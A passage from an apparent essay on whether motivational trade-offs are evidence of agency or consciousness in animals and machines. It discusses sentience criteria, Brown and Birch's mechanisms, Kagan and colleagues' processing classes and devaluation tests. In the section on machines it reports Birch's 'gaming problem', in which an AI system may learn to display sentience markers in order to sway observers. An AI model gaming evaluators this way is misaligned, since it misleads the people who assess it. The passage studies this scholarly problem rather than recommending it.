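A trade-off is weaker evidence of consciousness than of agency. If half of all agents and a tenth of non-agents are conscious, a 30% probability of agency gives a 22% probability of consciousness. A trade-off that raises the probability of agency to 77% raises the probability of consciousness to 41%, and even certainty about agency would raise it only to 50%. This calculation assumes that the trade-off bears on consciousness only through agency, whereas Cabanac would say that it is also direct evidence of feeling.

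The 2025 revision, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, presents the indicators as a way to adjust one's confidence that a particular system is conscious. The markers in the table work the same way. *From cacophony to hierarchy* adds that the revised method can accommodate theories on which consciousness depends on more than computation. Under a theory that requires a living body, a computer's trade-offs would carry little weight as evidence of consciousness, even if they matched an animal's exactly.

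The criteria for animals target sentience. *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, by Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues, describes a list of eight equally weighted criteria, of which motivational trade-offs are the fifth. Under this framework, an animal should be treated as sentient in animal welfare law if researchers have high confidence that it meets at least five.

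Zalucki and colleagues find that the nematode meets exactly five criteria, so it reaches the threshold only because its trade-offs count, and only if the confidence is high enough. But the fifth criterion, as worded, requires centralised processing that involves a common currency. The worm's crossing a fructose barrier more often when hungry is not evidence of either, so a strict reader would count only four criteria as met.

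Another weakness of equal counting is that some of the criteria overlap. One requires nociceptors, another requires brain regions that integrate information from different senses, and a third requires pathways between the two. An animal cannot meet the third without meeting the others. Suppose two features each have a ratio of 8, as in the second row of the table. Finding both raises the probability from 30% to 96% if they are independent, but only to 77% if the second always comes with the first.

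Fischer and colleagues also discuss cases that bear on the second column of the table. Critics of such lists look for the criteria in things that most people agree are not conscious, such as spinal cords detached from brains, plants and protozoa, unconscious humans, and mammals and birds with much of the brain removed or disconnected. Rats with this kind of brain damage still protect an injury, and cats can still learn simple associations. Slime moulds could be added to these cases, since they are single cells that make trade-offs. But there is no agreed set of things that lack agency, so a slime mould's trade-off counts as a false positive only for someone who has already decided that slime moulds are not agents.

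The threshold of five is deliberately low, to avoid overlooking animals that can suffer. Fischer and colleagues defend it by pointing out that the United States extended its Animal Welfare Act to some birds in 1970, although the evidence available in 1969 would have met only three of the eight criteria with high confidence. Nobody had yet tested birds for motivational trade-offs, and it would have been unfair to assume they lacked a capacity that hadn't been tested. This argument for caution does not apply to agency, because an agent that feels nothing does not suffer if we mistake it for a mere mechanism.

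### Seven ways to produce a trade-off

Brown and Birch respond to false alarms by asking what produces a trade-off. Their clearest example of a trade-off without feeling is the parasitoid wasp, which lays its eggs in caterpillars or aphids and has to decide when to leave one patch of hosts for another. Some species leave with a probability that depends on how many hosts they have encountered. Evolution shaped this rule so that the timing is nearly the best possible on average, and the wasp can follow it without representing what it would gain or lose.

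The table lists their seven mechanisms. The last column, which is not part of their classification, applies the strict laboratory standard of goal-directed action that outcome devaluation tests.

| Mechanism | How the trade-off arises | Involves sentience | Goal-directed in the strict sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious deliberation | The animal considers feelings along with other information in an explicit decision | Yes | Yes, if it considers outcomes |
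| Automatic affective competition | It has several feelings at once, and their relative strength settles what it does | Yes | Only if the feelings concern expected outcomes |
| Attention capture | Motives compete before reaching consciousness, and it feels only the winner | Yes | Only if the winner concerns an expected outcome |
| Affectively learned habits | Past feelings shaped the habit, and it may feel nothing when it chooses | Yes | No |
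| Unconscious capture | Unconscious states suppress one another | No | Not without further evidence |
| Unconsciously learned habits | An unconscious reward signal shaped the habit | No | No |
| Fixed decision rule | Evolution supplied an inflexible way of combining particular signals | No | No |

The last two columns differ for habits that past feelings have shaped. An animal with such a habit is sentient, but its behaviour does not depend on what the outcome is worth now. The table omits the opposite combination, in which a program could predict how much food and damage each route will bring, compare their present values and choose without feeling anything. Brown and Birch say that their list is incomplete, and this omission hardly matters for their question, but it matters a great deal for agency because unconscious planning of this kind would meet the strict standard, while most of the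 mechanisms in the table might not.

To judge which mechanism is at work, Brown and Birch look for further features. A trade-off is better evidence of sentience if the animal:

- connects good and bad with a representation of the world around it;
- combines information from several senses or over time;
- shows effects of the conflict on its attention and memory;
- has a fast, centralised way of deciding that takes over from slower ones as the stimulus becomes more intense.

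They judge that the trade-offs of rats, iguanas, fishes, hermit crabs and bees have some of these features and that the nematode's have none. Even when a trade-off has some of them, they do not regard it as strong evidence of sentience on its own.

A smooth trade-off is not one of these features. Balasko and Cabanac let thirsty rats drink a sweetened liquid at the end of a tunnel, and varied both the sweetness and the temperature. The rats drank more as either increased, and the results fitted a smooth surface that predicted how much a rat would drink at a new combination. This shows that neither sweetness nor temperature simply cancelled the other's effect. But any formula that adds sweetness and warmth also produces a smooth surface, so the result fits several of the seven mechanisms.

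The first two features also support agency, since an animal needs some representation of its surroundings to choose actions for their outcomes. The last feature may count against agency. When severe heat makes a person jump back before thinking, the heat hurts, but the person has less control over the movement than someone who decides to step away. So as the stimulus gets stronger, a trade-off can become better evidence of sentience but worse evidence of agency.

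Brown and Birch also point out that nobody knows how closely the ability to make trade-offs correlates with other possible markers across species. These include trace conditioning, in which an animal learns to connect two events separated by a gap in time, and reversal learning, in which it adjusts after the rewarded and unrewarded options swap places. Testing the same species for all three would show how much they overlap. If many animals made trade-offs but failed the other two tests, trade-offs would look more like a widespread solution to a common problem than a sign of a particular kind of mind.

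### What carries over to machines

When a rat and a person make similar trade-offs, their shared ancestry makes it likely that similar processes produce the behaviour. Ancestry gives weaker support for this inference in more distant relatives and none in machines, so whether a machine's trade-off is evidence of agency has to be judged by its mechanism alone.

Engineers could give a machine versions of all the features that Brown and Birch list. A robot can combine signals from cameras and temperature sensors, store them and place them on a map. Many computer processors slow down as they heat up and switch off if they get too hot. This response is fast and centralised, and it becomes more dominant as the heat increases, but nobody takes it as evidence that the processor is in pain. In language models, "attention" is a calculation that determines how much each part of a text affects the processing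 of other parts. The name alone does not make it similar to the attention that pain takes over in people.

In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) calls a related difficulty the gaming problem. An AI system or its designer may learn which features count as signs of sentience and produce them for that reason, so Birch says observers should discount any marker they have reason to think has been gamed. To return to the invented percentages, suppose a feature occurs in 80% of agents and 10% of non-agents, and designers then build it into non-agents until 80% of them have it too. Finding the feature now leaves the probability of agency at 30%, where it began. Trade-offs are easy to build in, since a designer only has to put two terms into a reward formula, and a language model may pick them up by imitating human text.

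Birch therefore proposes looking for "deep computational markers". If researchers found that a system had learned by itself to recreate a structure that some theory links to consciousness, such as a shared workspace that makes information available throughout the system, they should treat it as a sentience candidate. The structure would be better evidence than the behaviour because nobody had put it there to persuade an observer. Similarly, if a system trained only to collect reward had learned to predict outcomes and value them separately, without being designed to, that would be better evidence of agency than another trade-off.

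*Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* goes further by considering a hypothetical "Challenger-AI" that works on the same principles as current AI and has every feature on the list by Butlin, Long and colleagues. The paper argues that we should still be agnostic about whether such a system is conscious, even if the same features would be strong indicators of consciousness in an organism.

That conclusion need not extend to agency. If an agent is a system that selects actions using information about their outcomes, researchers can establish agency by finding out how the system selects its actions, without settling whether it has experiences. The agnosticism would extend to agency on Steward's account, because she requires an agent to have some form of subjectivity. The definition of agency therefore affects what a trade-off can show more in machines than in animals, where shared ancestry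 gives some reason to expect organisation and experience to go together.

### Measuring organisation instead of behaviour

Some researchers want to replace lists of behaviours with a measure of how a system works. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2025), Kagan, Earp and colleagues argue that behaviour can mislead, since the best poker player at the table may lose because of bad cards, and two systems may behave alike for different reasons. They propose a necessary condition for agency that should apply equally to animals, computer programs and neurons grown in a dish.

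They sort systems by how each turns an input I into a response R. Leaving out random noise, the three classes are:

- **Class I** reacts without memory, so R = αI, where α may drift over time but does not depend on the input.
- **Class II** has an internal state that carries information about the past, but transforms the input by a fixed rule T, so R = T(I).
- **Class III** changes the rule itself according to its own earlier responses, so that Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ), where G is the rule for making the change.

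According to Kagan and colleagues, only Class III systems can be agents, though not all Class III systems are. In an invented example, one system of each class receives an input of 4 three times in a row. The Class I system doubles its input, so it responds with 8, 8 and 8. The Class II system averages its current input with the previous one, starting from a previous input of 0, so it responds with 2, 4 and 4. The Class III system starts by doubling its input but halves its multiplier after any response above 6, so it responds with 8, 4 and 4.

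To show that the classes are measurable, Kagan and colleagues simulated a thermostat and two versions of a memristor, an electronic component whose resistance depends on the current or voltage it has received before. One memristor had a fixed rule, and the other slowly adjusted its sensitivity according to its own recent activity. They fed each device a wave whose frequency rose from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second and estimated the device's sensitivity in overlapping four-second windows. The thermostat's sensitivity stayed constant, and the fixed-rule memristor's stabilized. The adaptive memristor's sensitivity kept changing, which put it in Class III.

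The condition is therefore easy to meet. A single electronic component meets it in simulation, and *E. coli* apparently does too, because its own activity adjusts its receptors and so changes its response to the next stimulus. Because so many systems meet the condition, meeting it shows little, as in the third row of the first table. Failing to meet it would be informative if researchers could reliably tell which class a system belongs to.

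That is difficult because the line between Class II and Class III depends on how one describes the system. In the invented example, an observer could treat the changing multiplier as part of the system's memory. The device would then belong to Class II, because it always follows the same rule, "multiply the input by the number in memory, then halve that number if the response was above 6". Kagan and colleagues say that the ordinary memristor has a fixed rule although its resistance changes with its internal state. One could say the same of the adaptive memristor if its adjustable sensitivity counts as part of that state. They also place recurrent neural networks, which feed earlier results back into later steps, in Class III, though the connections in many such networks stay fixed after training. A language model in use raises the same problem, since its parameters stay fixed while each word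 it produces affects the next.

The measurement is behavioural. It compares the system's inputs with its outputs and doesn't examine its internal workings either. A Class I system may also drift for outside reasons, so a device that became more sensitive as its room warmed could produce a similar curve. To rule this out, experimenters would have to alter the system's own responses and check whether its sensitivity changed as a result.

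Making trade-offs and belonging to Class III are also independent. An animal that approached food whenever wF − D was above zero, with w fixed, would trade food against danger without changing its rule, whereas the adaptive memristor changes its rule but makes no trade-offs. Requiring both would exclude the simplest formulas, but a bacterium might still meet both conditions. Kagan and colleagues do not claim that their condition identifies agents, and they hold that agency gives a system moral status only if the system is conscious.

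In *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, Kapelko (2026) considers AI systems that might acquire goals of their own during training. He defines a system's degree of agency as its closeness to an ideal agent, which balances two conflicting drives, curiosity and empowerment. Curiosity drives the agent towards situations that it predicts badly, while empowerment drives it towards situations in which it has many options, each with a predictable effect. An agent with four actions that reliably lead to four different results has 2 bits of empowerment, because its choice determines which result occurs. It has none if all four actions lead to the same result, or if the results are random whatever it does. Kapelko calculates a system's closeness to the ideal by comparing the rewards that would produce its behaviour with those that would produce the ideal agent's.

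Balancing food against a shadow would not raise a hungry crayfish's score on this measure unless the choice also served curiosity or empowerment. Kapelko allows that others may redefine the ideal, so a score shows only how closely a system matches the definition somebody chose. The formula also needs correcting because it adds empowerment to a quantity the agent is supposed to minimise. Unless empowerment has a negative weight, the agent would seek as little influence as possible. Kapelko reports no measurements of real systems, so it is unclear whether the scores would distinguish a rat from a slime mould.

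A machine allows a more direct test because researchers can change what is inside it. Suppose a program has learned that a risky route leads to food and a safe route leads to water. Researchers could lower the stored value of food, leave the prediction about the route unchanged, and observe the program's next choice before it receives any new reward. If it switches to the safe route at once and still predicts that the risky one leads to food, its choice depends on both the predicted outcome and that outcome's current value. This is a devaluation test that does not require making an animal ill. It could not be run on a program that stores only a single number for each route, even if that program trades food against damage precisely, because the program has no separate value of food to change.
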